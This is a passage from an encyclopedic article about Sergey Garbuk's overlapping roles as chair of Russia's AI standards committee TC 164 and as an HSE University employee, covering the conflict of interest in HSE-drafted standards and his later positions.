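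The arrangement dates from the committee's early years. In October 2020 Hohlov listed four planned national standards on big data, all with federal funding, and HSE was to write two of them. One was about what a technical specification for big data work should contain. Its final draft and its approval were both due on 1 November 2021. The other HSE standard also had a single date for both steps. Hohlov allowed three months between the steps for one of the remaining standards and a year for the other.

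The planned dates leave no time for members to vote between the final draft and approval. However, they may be only rough entries in a table, and they do not show that HSE's drafts received an easier review.

Garbuk's own job increased the overlap, because HSE University employed him to build up a portfolio of research orders, and a state contract to write a standard is one. It is not known whether his office handled these contracts or how much HSE earned from them. The summary of the committee's 2022 report gives the number of state-funded drafts but not the amount of funding, and there is no official figure on record for the committee's budget.

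The law permits an organisation to write drafts and help review them. It defines a technical committee as a way to cooperate on both tasks, and it requires Rosstandart to ensure equal representation of the parties when it forms one. Neither the law's article on committees nor the shipbuilding charter requires a chair to step aside when his employer wrote the draft.

It makes sense to let developers take part in the review, because few organisations in Russia can write a technical standard for AI and excluding them would remove much of the expertise. HSE was also only one of 63 members, and Rosstandart had to approve the result. The chair's power to decide whether an objection is fundamental is a greater concern than HSE's single vote. Handing that decision to a deputy from another organisation whenever HSE was the developer would have addressed the conflict with little difficulty.

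No published criticism or defence of HSE's double role is known, but some criticism of technical committees in general applies. S. V. Pugachev, a member of Rosstandart's appeals commission, wrote that he had repeatedly dealt with problems over admitting new members, the "administrative" replacement of chairs and breaches of the consensus rules. He blamed the lack of clear rules for committees and did not single out TC 164. His article discusses the debates of 2018–2020, and the rules have since changed. *New edition of GOST R 1.1-2020* (2020) announced a revised standard for committees in October 2020, and parliament amended the law that December.

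At TC 164's meeting in March 2022, O. V. Nikolaenko of the company National Technologies made a similar complaint, asking for a set procedure for membership applications and for members to receive the records of votes on draft standards. Members without those records could not easily check the chair's decisions on consensus. The committee's press service did not report how Garbuk responded.

Garbuk apparently left HSE around the turn of 2025, ending the overlap between his HSE and TC 164 roles. His new institute, VINITI, hosted and helped organise a conference session for TC 164 on 11 December 2025.

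### Current status and other expert bodies

The Institute of the Information Society's notice of that session is also the latest known source to name Garbuk as chair of TC 164. The committee was still submitting standards in 2026, but the announcements do not mention its chair. Garbuk remained chair while at least three people served as secretary between 2019 and the end of 2022.

The same notice lists him as chair of "TC 164/ITC 566". ITC stands for interstate technical committee, a body that prepares standards for use in several countries, mainly former Soviet republics. His only other recorded memberships of expert bodies are his seats on two bodies at HSE's AI centre.

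Garbuk does not appear to belong to the presidential commission on AI, which Vladimir Putin created in February 2026 to coordinate the work of federal agencies, regions and companies. When it was founded, the news site Meduza (2026) named ministers, security officials and business leaders as members but not Garbuk, although the list may be incomplete. A decree of 26 November 2026 made Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko a co-chair and removed Dmitry Grigorenko, and the legal information service Garant (2026) did not mention Garbuk in its account of these changes.
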